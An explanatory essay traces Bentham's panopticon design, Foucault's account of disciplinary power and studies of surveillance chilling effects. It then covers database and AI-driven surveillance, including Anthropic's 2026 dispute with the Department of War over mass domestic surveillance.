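# Bentham's panopticon, Foucault's reading of it, and AI surveillance

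## What did Bentham design, and how was it meant to work?

The panopticon is a design for a circular prison in which an inspector, hidden at the centre, can see into every cell around the edge. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) described it in a series of letters dated 1787, published them in 1791, and spent about twenty years trying, without success, to get the British government to build one. The plan is famous now mostly because the French philosopher Michel Foucault used it in 1975 as his model of a power that works by making watched people control themselves, and because people still invoke it in arguments about cameras, databases and artificial intelligence. The version they use leaves out much of what Bentham proposed, including the parts he thought would keep the inspector honest.

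Bentham is better known as the founder of modern utilitarianism, which judges actions and laws by how much happiness they produce. He held that people decide what to do by weighing expected pleasure against expected pain. He thought offenders weighed these badly and gave in to immediate temptation. Davie's *The Panopticon* quotes his remark that offenders "require unremitted inspection".

The idea for the building came from Bentham's younger brother Samuel, as Bentham always said. Samuel, a naval engineer, managed workshops at Krichev, Prince Potemkin's estate in the Russian Empire, and planned a new workshop that one man could oversee from the middle. Steadman (2012), in *Samuel Bentham's Panopticon*, cites the historian Simon Werrett's view that the craftsmen Samuel had brought over from Britain worried him as much as the Russian peasants did. War with the Ottoman Empire broke out in 1787,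 Potemkin sold the estate, and the workshop was never completed. By then Jeremy, who was staying with his brother, had seen other uses for the idea. In December 1786 he told a friend that he had just finished a series of letters to his father about it. The letters were published in Dublin in 1791, and two postscripts, far longer than the letters, followed in London the same year.

### The building

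Bentham gives the plan in the second and third letters of *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*. The cells form a ring. Each has a large window in the outer wall and, on the side facing the centre, an iron grating too light to block the view. Daylight enters from behind the prisoner, so anyone looking from the centre sees him against it. The walls between cells run inwards like the spokes of a wheel and continue three feet past the gratings, so no prisoner can see his neighbours. An empty ring 14 feet wide separates the cells from the inspector's lodge, a round room 35 feet across in the middle of the building.

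Hiding the inspector took more ingenuity than exposing the prisoners. The lodge needs windows all round, so blinds cover them up to the height a prisoner's eye can reach. Light passing through the lodge would still show the prisoners whether anyone was inside, so Bentham divided the room into quarters with two crossing partitions. An open door in a partition would let the light through again, so he cut each partition in two and set one half back from the other by the width of a doorway, leaving a gap to walk through. At night, lamps with reflectors outside the lodge windows light the cells. A thin tin tube runs from each cell to the lodge, which saves shouting and keeps other prisoners from overhearing that the inspector is busy.

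Bentham took the 100-foot diameter from his brother Samuel's workshop, a size Samuel had chosen to suit the available timber. That gives 48 cells to a storey, each six feet wide at the outer wall. The floor of the lodge is about four and a half feet above the floor of the lowest cells, so a standing man's eyes are roughly level with the floor of the storey above, and he can see into both storeys without moving. One storey of lodge therefore serves two storeys of cells. Two storeys hold 96 prisoners in a building 18 feet high, four hold 192, and six hold 288 at a height of 54 feet.

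### The inspection principle

In the first letter, Bentham argued that any place that keeps people under inspection works better the more constantly the inspectors can see them. Inspectors would ideally watch each person at every instant. Since that is impossible, the next best thing is for each person to have reason at every instant to believe that someone is watching him, "not being able to satisfy himself to the contrary". The blinds, the staggered partitions and the tubes all keep the prisoner from finding out whether anyone is watching.

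In his fifth letter, Bentham wrote that he wanted prisoners to believe they were being watched, and also wanted each man to be really under inspection for as much of the time as possible. If only belief counted, he wrote, a building of almost any shape would do. This is hard to reconcile with Davie's conclusion, shared by many other readers, that Bentham cared about "not the reality but the illusion of permanent surveillance". The inspector has to know that the discipline is working, and he has to instruct men who are learning a trade. Prisoners would also soon discover a bluff, because a man will try a slight offence, then a slightly larger one if nothing happens, until even someone with no head for figures can tell a loose inspection from a strict one.

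Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose one inspector looks into each of 96 cells for 5 seconds in turn, so a full round takes 480 seconds, or 8 minutes. If a prisoner breaks a rule for 30 seconds at a random moment, the inspector sees it only if those 30 seconds overlap with the 5 seconds he gives to that cell. The chance of this is (30 + 5)/480, or about 7 per cent. If the prisoner does the same thing ten times, at unrelated moments, the chance that the inspector sees it at least once is about 53 per cent. The inspector always sees some of an act that lasts 10 minutes, because it is longer than a full round.

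On these figures, the lone inspector is very good at stopping a man from digging through a wall but poor at stopping him from pocketing a tool. That fits Bentham's view that nobody would try to escape from such a building, because escape takes "a work of hours and days". It also shows why small offences worried him. The figures slightly understate the inspector's reach, because the circular shape lets him see half the cells at once from one position in the lodge, and a sudden movement may catch his eye.

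Bentham's other remedy was to add unpaid watchers. He wanted the head keeper to live in the lodge with as large a family as possible. He expected that the family, confined there with little else to look at, would watch the prisoners as idle people in towns watch the street. In the example above, a second person looking round independently would raise the chance of catching the 30-second offence from 7 to about 14 per cent.

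It is doubtful that the concealment would have worked. By the time of the postscripts, Bentham had replaced solitary confinement with shared cells, and the architect Willey Reveley had helped him redraw the building. In the new design, warders walked round screened galleries between the lodge and the cells. Steadman points out that a warder who spotted trouble would have had to leave his screen, take a staircase and cross a bridge in full view of the open-fronted cells. Prisoners could also have signalled to one another across the ring, and the galleries blocked much of the view from the centre. Steadman quotes a former inmate of Stateville, an Illinois prison with round cell blocks from the early twentieth century, who said that the prisoners knew "all the time where the screw is". That is one man's recollection of a later building with a glazed guard post, but the problem he describes follows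 from the geometry, because a grating that lets the inspector see in also lets the prisoner see out.

### Who watches the inspector

In the sixth letter, Bentham addresses the old Latin question of who will guard the guards. He observes that in an ordinary jail, a prisoner mistreated by a turnkey has almost no chance of telling the governor. In the panopticon, the head keeper can see his staff as easily as he can see the prisoners, and can punish staff for any misconduct he sees.

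The head keeper also had to be supervised. Magistrates were supposed to inspect prisons, but they disliked the work and feared catching fever. A visitor who had to open nine hundred cells one by one also gave the staff time to tidy the rest and coach the inmates. From the panopticon's lodge, a visitor would see everything at once. Bentham estimated that inspecting the whole of Newgate, London's best-known jail, would take a quarter of an hour if it were built on this plan. He also proposed letting in the public, which he called "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". Unlike the prisoners, these visitors would be able to see the keeper, and they would serve as witnesses if he abused his position, whether they had come to see a relative or out of curiosity.

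There are good objections to this. Davie notes that visitors might have come for the spectacle, or approved of cruelty when they saw it. In 1811 a parliamentary committee asked Bentham how the staff could act as a check on a governor who hired them and could dismiss them. He answered that a frightened officer could pass his complaint to an outsider, and that even if every officer sided with the governor, the prisoners could complain themselves. The safeguard therefore depended entirely on outsiders visiting regularly and caring about what they saw, and he could not ensure either.

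### A keeper with money at stake

Besides relying on publicity, Bentham wanted to hand the prison to a private contractor, because he expected salaried officials to be idle or corrupt. The contract would go to whoever offered the best terms. The contractor would keep the profits of the prisoners' labour and hold the post for life unless proved guilty of misconduct. In exchange, he would have to publish his accounts on oath, so that rivals could see what the business was worth and bid accordingly for the next prison.

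Bentham gave the contractor great power over the prisoners. The contractor could not starve them, and Bentham preferred that he not beat them. They would always have plenty of bad bread and water, but they had to earn anything better at whatever wage he chose to pay, and buy it from him at whatever price he chose to charge. Bentham cheerfully asked what other master could bring idle workmen close to starvation "without suffering them to go elsewhere".

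Bentham devised a kind of life insurance to give such a man a reason to keep his prisoners alive. If 15 of 300 prisoners, or one in twenty, might be expected to die in a year, the government would give the contractor £10 for each expected death, £150 in all. At the end of the year he would pay back £10 for every prisoner who had actually died, so he would keep £50 if ten died and lose £50 if twenty did. Escapes could count in the same way. The scheme was clever because no official had to decide whether a death was the contractor's fault, which a negligent keeper would dispute. But a £10 payment would discourage neglect only where the neglect saved him less than that, and Bentham allowed that the payment might have to be £20.

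Bentham had himself in mind for the job of contractor. Davie quotes a private note in which he lists his qualifications, although in print he had called an unchecked contractor "the cruellest of vampires".

### Factories, hospitals and schools

Bentham began with the prison because he thought it the most complicated case. He reasoned that if the plan could combine safe custody, solitude, forced labour and instruction there, it could manage any smaller set of aims elsewhere. The title page also lists workhouses, factories, madhouses, hospitals and schools, and in the later letters he adjusts the design to each. In factories, he thought inspection useful mainly where workers were paid by time, since a man paid by the piece has his own reason to work. Hospital patients would have curtains instead of gratings and could choose whether to be seen. He expected separate cells under inspection to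 make most chains unnecessary for the insane. In the later 1790s he also planned a national network of 250 panopticon poorhouses, each for up to 2,000 people, as Philip Schofield writes in his preface to *The Correspondence of Jeremy Bentham*.

Bentham had the most trouble with schools. He listed the doubts a parent might have about a master who watched the child constantly, ending with the fear that such a school would turn out "a set of machines under the similitude of men". He replied that happiness was the only test. Whether people called the pupils soldiers, monks or machines, "so they were but happy ones, I should not care". He described the letter on schools as a light-hearted piece, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, his answer is consistent with his other beliefs, and in giving it he concedes much of the objection.

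### Why nobody built it

Bentham offered the prison to the government of William Pitt on 23 January 1791. An Act of 1794 allowed the Treasury to contract for it but did not secure the site he wanted, at Battersea Rise. The owner, Earl Spencer, refused to give it up, and landowners at Woolwich also refused him. He eventually got flood-prone land at Millbank, beside the Thames. It was bought with public money in 1799 according to Davie, though Schofield's preface gives 1798.

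Bentham and the government drew up a contract but never signed it. *Jeremy Bentham and Australia* (Causer, Finn and Schofield) describes a Treasury minute of August 1800 that gave reasons for dropping the scheme, including the improved state of New South Wales, where Britain was already shipping convicts. In June 1803 Bentham learned that the government would not go ahead.

Interest in a national penitentiary revived in 1810. George Holford, a member of Parliament with a rival plan, chaired the committee that questioned Bentham the following spring. In its report of 31 May 1811, the committee objected mainly that the contractor would make nearly all the rules himself and would have an interest in getting as much profitable work as possible out of his prisoners, whatever the effect on their religious instruction and reform. Bentham kept lobbying until February 1813, when a friend wrote to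 him that the Home Secretary would not go against the committee.

Bentham received £23,779 in compensation. Davie dates the payment to October 1823, but this appears to be a mistake for 1813, since the land passed to the Crown in October 1813, according to the history blog 1812now (2012). The government had already started work at Millbank. The prison that opened there in 1816 stood on the land meant for Bentham's but followed another architect's design, and Bentham called it the "Non-Panopticon".

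## What did Foucault see in it, and do watched people discipline themselves?

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) thought Bentham's panopticon contained the formula for a new way of governing individuals, and he complained that people had dismissed it as a bizarre little utopia. He made the case in "Panopticism", a chapter of *Discipline & Punish*, which came out in French in 1975 and in a much-used English edition in 1995. He called this way of governing disciplinary power, which shapes conduct by observing, recording, comparing and training people, whereas kings had relied on force and public punishment.

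### From the plague town to the panopticon

The chapter opens with a late seventeenth-century order for towns struck by plague. The town is divided into quarters, each under an intendant, and each street has a syndic, who locks every household in from outside and gives the key to the intendant. Bread and wine reach the houses through small wooden channels. Every day the syndic calls the residents to their windows by name, and anyone who fails to appear must be accounted for. Reports of deaths, illnesses and complaints go from syndic to intendant to magistrate. Anyone who leaves home without permission risks death.

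Foucault contrasts this with the treatment of lepers, whom towns drove out and left as an undivided mass, whereas the plague order kept everyone in and sorted them one by one. He thought nineteenth-century asylums, prisons and reformatories combined the two by shutting away unwanted people and then studying each one individually. His source for the plague order is a set of instructions, so it is evidence of what magistrates wanted, not of what the townspeople did.

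The plague town was an emergency measure enforced by the threat of death. Foucault saw the panopticon as a form of discipline for ordinary times, which anyone could use wherever a group had to be given a task or made to behave a certain way. It was cheap, needed little violence, and was meant to make people more useful as well as more obedient.

Foucault described power in the panopticon as "visible and unverifiable". The inmate always sees the tower but can never find out whether anyone in it is looking at him. Foucault concluded that it hardly matters who is in the tower. The director's family, friends or servants could do the job, whatever their motive, with the same effect on the inmate. Because the inmate knows he can be seen, he applies the constraint to himself and "becomes the principle of his own subjection".

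### Records, comparison and norms

Foucault gave as much weight to what the observers write down as to the more famous tower. Separate cells let a doctor compare symptoms, a teacher rank pupils and a foreman time his workers. The building could also be used to test punishments or teaching methods. In his account, the law defines everyone by the same general rules, whereas discipline places people on a scale around a norm and measures how far each falls short. These records make new kinds of knowledge possible, including child psychology and psychiatry, and this knowledge gives teachers and doctors more power over the people in the records.

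Foucault describes two routes to self-control without clearly separating them. A convict who behaves because somebody may be watching has a reason to stop once he learns that the tower is empty. But a pupil who has spent years being marked and ranked may keep measuring himself against the class even when nobody is watching. Evidence that people control themselves when they think they may be watched therefore doesn't show that they keep doing so when they know they aren't.

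Foucault calls the spread of these methods through society panopticism. He describes three changes, mostly in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. First, armies, workshops and schools, which had used discipline to prevent desertion, theft and idleness, began using it to increase what people could do. Second, institutions began to look beyond their own walls. A Christian school could use a pupil's absence as a pretext to question the neighbours, and to ask the parents whether they knew their prayers and how many beds they had. Third, the state took over much of the discipline, above all through the police. The Paris police had 48 commissaires and 20 inspectors, with paid observers and informers below them, and their reports covered attitudes and suspicions as well as crimes. Foucault thought discipline had worked its way into the other kinds of power without replacing them all.

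### How well does this fit Bentham?

Foucault's reading fits Bentham's plan badly on one central point. Bentham insisted in his fifth letter on real inspection, which Foucault treats as dispensable. Foucault writes that the perfection of the panopticon's power should tend to make its actual exercise unnecessary, and that the prisoner "has no need in fact" of constant observation, though the word "tend" softens the first claim.

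Some critics also go too far in saying that Foucault ignores public inspection. He describes the visitors and cites Bentham's idea of a tribunal of the world. He writes that there is "no risk, therefore" of tyranny, since society as a whole can supervise the supervisors. It is hard to tell whether he endorses this or only follows Bentham's reasoning. Either way, he goes straight on to the spread of discipline without asking whether visitors could restrain a bad governor. Bentham meant public inspection as a check, but Foucault treats it as another feature of the machine. A few pages later, he describes discipline as a relation in which the same side always has more power.

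Bentham scholars have taken this criticism further. In *Bentham's Prison* (1993), a history of the scheme based on Bentham's manuscripts, Janet Semple objected that Foucault had taken the plan out of the context of the penal reform of its day. The alternatives were filthy jails, prison ships and transportation to Australia, and much of Bentham's plan was humane by comparison. Anne Brunon-Ernst, who edited *Beyond Foucault* (2012), pointed out that Bentham described several panopticons. After the prison, he planned one for paupers and one for a school, and in his late constitutional writings he reversed the idea so that the public watches the officials. Foucault's chapter draws almost entirely on the prison plan.

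Foucault's defenders reply that he was describing a model of power, not a prison, and the text supports them. He calls the panopticon "the diagram of a mechanism of power reduced to its ideal form", with every obstacle and all resistance left out. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody built Bentham's prison, but it doesn't show whether people really discipline themselves when watched, because it leaves out the resistance that would appear if they didn't. Foucault also made a claim about actual people when he wrote that we, in modern society, are "in the panoptic machine".

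### Reading Wikipedia after Snowden

People who think they are being watched may respond in at least three ways. They may hide the forbidden act by doing it elsewhere or in another way. They may obey for as long as they think someone is looking. Or they may accept the rule as their own and keep it even when they are sure they are alone. Only the third response would make a watcher permanently unnecessary. Writers on surveillance often conflate the three, and most studies cannot distinguish between them.

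The best-known study concerns the chilling effect, a change in lawful behaviour caused by the fear of being watched or punished. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed a programme called PRISM that collected data from internet companies. Internet users now had good reason to think they might be watched but no way to check, much like Bentham's prisoner.

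Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, looked for the effect in Wikipedia's traffic. For the 2016 article *Chilling Effects*, he took the keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security listed under terrorism when it monitored social media, and found 48 English Wikipedia articles to match, such as those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He then counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, 81 million in all. His method, called an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

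views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + β₃ × months since the disclosures + error

Here β₂ is the sudden jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in the slope.

Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million to 2.25 million, or about 19 per cent (Penney gives 19.5). The fitted lines showed an immediate drop of more than 30 per cent, but the article on Hamas distorted this figure because it drew enormous traffic during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent, and a monthly gain of about 41,000 views turned into a monthly loss of about 26,000. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15 per cent that June, which leaves about ten percentage points of the drop that the disclosures could explain.

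Penney also compared the 30 articles most likely to worry readers with articles on less alarming subjects. Views of the worrying articles fell by 26 per cent. Views of articles on domestic security agencies fell by 19 per cent in one version of the analysis, which was not statistically significant, and by 7 per cent once he corrected for neighbouring months tending to be similar. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, fell by 2 per cent. A chilling effect would produce this pattern, though the size of the drop depends a good deal on the choice of model.

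The figures ended up in court because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was suing the NSA. The government hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to dispute them. In his *Second Declaration* (2019), he pointed out that views of the 48 articles had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before Snowden's leaks became public. The Boston Marathon bombing that April probably led many people to look up bombs. He added that traffic usually dips in summer, when students are away, and that data running to 2018 showed no lasting decline.

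Salzberg also objected that the counts left out views from mobile phones. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an otherwise admiring review, had noted the same omission. By his figures, the mobile share of views rose from about 12 per cent to 32 per cent over the period. If the total audience had stayed the same size, this alone would have cut desktop views by about 23 per cent, or roughly 0.8 per cent a month. Penney found a decline of about 1.2 per cent a month after June 2013. The move to phones could therefore explain much of the later decline, but not a sudden drop or the rise before it.

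The *Second Penney Declaration* (2019), written for Wikimedia's lawyers, answered these criticisms. Penney tried putting the break in other months and found that June fitted best. Salzberg replied that all these models still assumed a single break and did not account for the news or the seasons. The two men were working for opposing sides in a lawsuit. On balance, some readers probably did turn away in June 2013, but the evidence for a lasting chill is weak.

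Page counts also don't show whether those readers gave up reading about dirty bombs or read about them on another site. Nor is there any sign that readers came to think such reading was wrong. When people badly wanted to know something, they still looked it up. The Hamas article had 1.22 million views in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, compared with 929,000 in November 2012, though the comparison is rough because the 2014 conflict was much longer.

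Penney's survey of 415 internet users gave a similar result. He asked how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62, below the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale.

### Web searches

Penney had borrowed much of his design from Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), they used Google's published data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had scored the terms for sensitivity. Penney gives their main result as a 5 per cent fall in searches for sensitive terms. In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), the statistics blog StatsChat called the American change "small but definite" and said it was a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

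According to Priceonomics, users abroad cut back on searches that were merely embarrassing, such as "escorts", but Americans did not. If that is right, Americans were reacting to one particular watcher and what it might object to, which looks more like caution than a general habit of self-discipline. The fall may also have lasted only a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Salzberg notes that in a later version of the paper, the effect shrank and lost statistical significance when Marthews and Tucker added more variables. As with Wikipedia, someone who switched search engines would look the same in the data as someone who stopped searching.

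### Workers, students and street cameras

Workplaces should suit Foucault's theory better, since employers can watch the same people for years and compare their output. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring raised stress, but they found no evidence that it improved performance. The lack of improvement matters because Foucault claimed that discipline makes people more productive as well as more docile. The studies mostly measured work done under monitoring, so the result is evidence about obedience and not about what workers came to believe.

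Chase Thiel and colleagues came closer to the question of accepted norms in a paper on monitoring and rule-breaking, also from the early 2020s. In their experiment, people who had been told they were under electronic monitoring cheated more than people who had not. Thiel attributes this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct, since policing it has become somebody else's job. Fair treatment weakened the effect. One experiment is limited evidence, but the result goes against the idea that the watched person takes over the watcher's role. A stronger test would check whether people still kept the rules after the monitoring had ended.

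Remote exams, in which software or a human invigilator watches students through their webcams, closely resemble Bentham's arrangement. For *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 disabled students who had taken such exams. The students worried that the system would mistake their ordinary movements for cheating, and having to manage their appearance on camera distracted them from the exam. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. The researchers did not measure cheating, and they describe the existing evidence on whether such systems prevent it as inconclusive. But when an innocent student sits unnaturally still to avoid being flagged, the monitoring has changed their behaviour without preventing any wrongdoing.

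The largest body of evidence is on street cameras. Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed forty years of studies in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and the cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes in which staff actively watched the screens did better than schemes that only recorded. Here Bentham looks right and Foucault wrong, because real inspection adds to the effect of possible inspection. These studies measure recorded crime in a place, which falls whether thieves behave themselves there or go somewhere else, so they don't show that anyone became more honest.

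### Deterrence or conformity?

The usual explanation of chilling effects is deterrence, in which people weigh the risk of punishment and keep quiet when it is too high. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) describes this with a mathematical model in which a person's choice depends on how much he wants to dissent, how bold he is, how closely the authorities watch, how much they tolerate and how harshly they punish. Under perfect surveillance, the bold defy the authorities and everyone else censors himself completely, however much he wants to dissent. Nobody's opinions change in this model. One of the paper's examples is the fall in Wikipedia reading.

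Penney now thinks deterrence explains too little. Nobody seems to have been prosecuted for reading Wikipedia, and most people know too little law to weigh the risk of punishment. In his 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, he argues that people under threat conform, often without noticing it, because they have evolved to stay safe by staying with the group. In a 2026 book review, Te-Ying Chen gives the example of a bus stop, where people queue, although no law requires it, because those who push in get scolded.

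In an interview with Justin Hendrix published as *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney said the effect is stronger when people are being observed, are unsure about the rules or what is being collected, are personally targeted, or face someone powerful. He also cited his newer study with the legal scholar Danielle Citron, which found a chilling effect in Google and Wikipedia data after the US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision removed the constitutional right to abortion.

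This is closer to Foucault's view, since conformity produces new behaviour as well as suppressing the old. But we can't use the traffic data to tell which of the two theories is right. Someone who overestimates the danger of reading about bombs will avoid the article, and so will someone who assumes without thinking about it that respectable people don't read such things. The evolutionary part of the argument is even harder to test.

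A recent natural experiment offers some support to both sides. Early in 2025, a list of words that the US government was flagging became public. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) found that economists at universities more dependent on federal money then cut back on work about gender, race and the environment that used the flagged words, relative to other economists in the United States and Britain. Deterrence predicts this stronger reaction, because these economists had more to lose. Yet the result hardly changed when Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, so economists were also cautious in work the government was not paying for. The pressure was political, and surveillance was only part of it. The study also measured only the words economists used, which they can change without changing their views.

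Penney's theory differs from Foucault's on where the norm comes from. In the panopticon the inspector sets the standard, and the walls between the cells stop the prisoners from setting one of their own. Penney told Hendrix that watched people conform to the group they identify with, and may become more hateful if that group is hateful. Most people under surveillance today can see and talk to one another, so watching them may produce a good deal of conformity, but not to the standard the watcher wanted.

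## What changes when the watcher is a database, a company or an AI?

The panopticon needs an inspector, or at least an inmate who thinks there is one. In *The Mode of Information* (1990), the American historian Mark Poster argued that databases had made both unnecessary. He used the term "superpanopticon" for surveillance by databases that people add information to through everyday transactions. 藤谷 (2006), in *管理社会における電子政府について*, an essay on electronic government, quotes Poster describing it as a system with no walls, windows, towers or guards. Poster thought people had grown used to taking part. They apply for social security cards, driving licences, credit cards and library cards, carry them everywhere, and add to a file whenever they use one.

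In time the file becomes a second identity. Lenders and officials who have never met the person act on it, and the person may not know it exists. Poster imagined a distant database informing government agencies about him as they made decisions affecting his life. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *David Lyon*, a page of quotations, the sociologist wrote that Bentham's panopticon produces people who want to improve their inner lives, whereas the superpanopticon produces objects, who may never find out how a computer has classified them.

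In March 2024 Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that General Motors had been passing records of American drivers' behaviour to data brokers, who supplied them to insurers. One man near Seattle, whose premium had gone up by 21 per cent, asked for his file and found records of 640 trips, including instances of speeding and hard braking.

Foucault's account doesn't cover this case, because it depends on prisoners knowing they may be watched from the tower. The driver didn't know he was being watched, so he drove as he always had, and his premium went up anyway. Sorting and prediction work even on people who don't know about them. Drivers who find out may well start braking gently, controlling themselves as prisoners were meant to under the tower, but the insurer can charge by risk either way.

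The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who had known Foucault well, argued in his May 1990 essay *Postscript on the Societies of Control* that discipline was already giving way to control. He wrote that discipline worked inside closed places. A person went from family to school to barracks to factory, starting from zero in each, and each pressed him into a fixed shape like a mould. Control works in the open, changes constantly and never ends. Merit pay that keeps varying replaces the fixed wage, and endless training replaces school.

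Deleuze's best example came from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where people raise a barrier with an electronic card to leave their flat, street or district. The card might fail on a given day or between certain hours. Deleuze thought the barrier mattered less than the computer tracking everyone's position. Someone whose card fails stays where he is, whatever he thinks of the rule, so nobody has to train him to accept it. Deleuze's essay is a sketch with little evidence, and he was too quick to declare prisons, schools and hospitals finished. But courts now routinely use the electronic tags he mentioned to keep offenders at home at set hours.

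### Companies that sell predictions

Elmer (2003) argued that a theory of panoptic surveillance had to explain how computer networks shape consumers' choices with rewards as well as punishments. The best-known account of the businesses that do this is by Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor. Buschauer's *Datavisions* (2016) points out that Zuboff had written about the "panoptic power" of information technology in workplaces in the 1980s. By the time she published *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she thought the comparison with the panopticon no longer fitted.

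Surveillance capitalism, in Zuboff's sense, is a business model that collects data on people's behaviour in order to predict and influence it for profit. A search engine, for example, records what people type and uses some of it to improve the results. It also records much that the service doesn't need, such as where people were, what time it was and how long they hesitated. Zuboff calls this extra data behavioural surplus. The company uses it to estimate how likely each person is to click, buy or turn up somewhere, and sells the benefit of those estimates to advertisers and other businesses. Finally, the company begins to steer people, because it can most safely predict behaviour it has helped to cause. Zuboff gives the example of the phone game *Pokémon Go*, whose makers charged businesses for bringing players to their premises.

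Zuboff separates this from the panopticon because the prisoner has to think about the inspector. A company that makes money from predicting behaviour would rather people carried on as usual, because guarded behaviour makes worse data. It also has no norm for them to absorb, and it doesn't matter what they believe as long as they click. This surveillance is also harder to escape, because a prisoner can hope to leave the building but it is hard to live without a phone.

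The writer Cory Doctorow objected, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), that Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies tell their customers. They may be good at finding people who were about to buy something and much worse at changing anyone's mind. Suppose a shop makes £50 on each sale, and a company finds people who have a 1 per cent chance of buying after they see an advert. Each advert looks worth 50p. But if the same people had a 0.9 per cent chance of buying without it, the advert added only 0.1 percentage points and was worth 5p. Doctorow argues that the companies' real power comes from monopoly.

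Zuboff's defenders can reply that a weak influence matters when a company applies it to enough people. She discusses an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American elections, which Robert Bond and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2012. Some users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Bond and colleagues estimated that the messages produced about 340,000 extra votes, although the direct effect on any one user was a fraction of a percentage point. The experiment is good evidence that a company can slightly influence many people without their noticing. It is weaker support for the last step of Zuboff's argument, because many of these people probably already meant to vote, and the reminder didn't depend on a detailed profile of each of them.

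### What AI adds

Until recently, computers worked best with structured records such as purchases and clicks. Interpreting a conversation or a street scene took a person, which was expensive. Bentham's lone inspector, with 96 cells to look into, would usually have missed a brief offence. A hypothetical city with 1,000 cameras would produce 168,000 hours of video a week, and watching it all would take 4,200 people working 40 hours each. If software could examine every feed and pass on one hour in a thousand, four or five people could check those hours. This would work only if the software picked out the right ones. But a lack of staff no longer rules out the constant inspection that Bentham called impossible.

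Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how far AI surveillance might go in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He was writing about AI more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, running in millions of copies. Such AI, he argued, could probably break into any computer system, then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A government could use it to list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never openly said so, and to stamp out disloyal groups before they grew. He called this "a true panopticon on a scale that we don't see today", even in China.

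Amodei also worried that AI would remove a limit on autocrats, who have always needed many people to carry out repression, some of whom refuse. Because AI needs so few operators, it could also help a democratic government bypass its own safeguards. He thought it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. Such recordings used to be harmless because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties.

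The list of silent dissenters is the most speculative part of this. Guessing what people think from what they leave unsaid would produce many mistakes, though a government that didn't mind punishing the wrong people could still use an inaccurate list. The list is also further from Bentham than Amodei's phrase suggests, because it would work best if nobody knew about it. People who did know would be careful about what they said.

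Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, looked forward to something closer to Bentham's panopticon. At a meeting with financial analysts in September 2024, he described AI monitoring video from cameras on police officers, in cars and elsewhere. The police would be supervised all the time, and AI would report any problem. "Citizens will be on their best behavior", he predicted, because of the constant recording and reporting. Like Bentham, Ellison favors watching the guards as well as the public, and his cameras too can only change people's behavior if people know about them. Street cameras have had only a modest effect on crime so far, but they didn't use software like the kind Ellison described, so his prediction remains largely untested.

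### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, disagreed about surveillance, among other things. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but objected to mass domestic surveillance because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's whole life.

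The department wanted Claude for any lawful use, and Amodei said it had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if the company refused. The two sides differed most over who should decide what is allowed where the law has fallen behind the technology. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, the security analyst Vivek Chilukuri called it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its tools within the law, though he also wanted clearer rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought its existing policies on AI and autonomous weapons were adequate and blamed the dispute mainly on personalities and politics. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, didn't want either the Pentagon or a company writing the rules. Feldstein's position seems the soundest, since a supplier can change its terms or lose the contract, and "any lawful use"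 restrains very little where Congress has passed no relevant law.

The government did apply the label, under two separate legal powers, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that Lin found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. According to Gellis and Masnick (2026), she permanently blocked the government's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's products, and held that it violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

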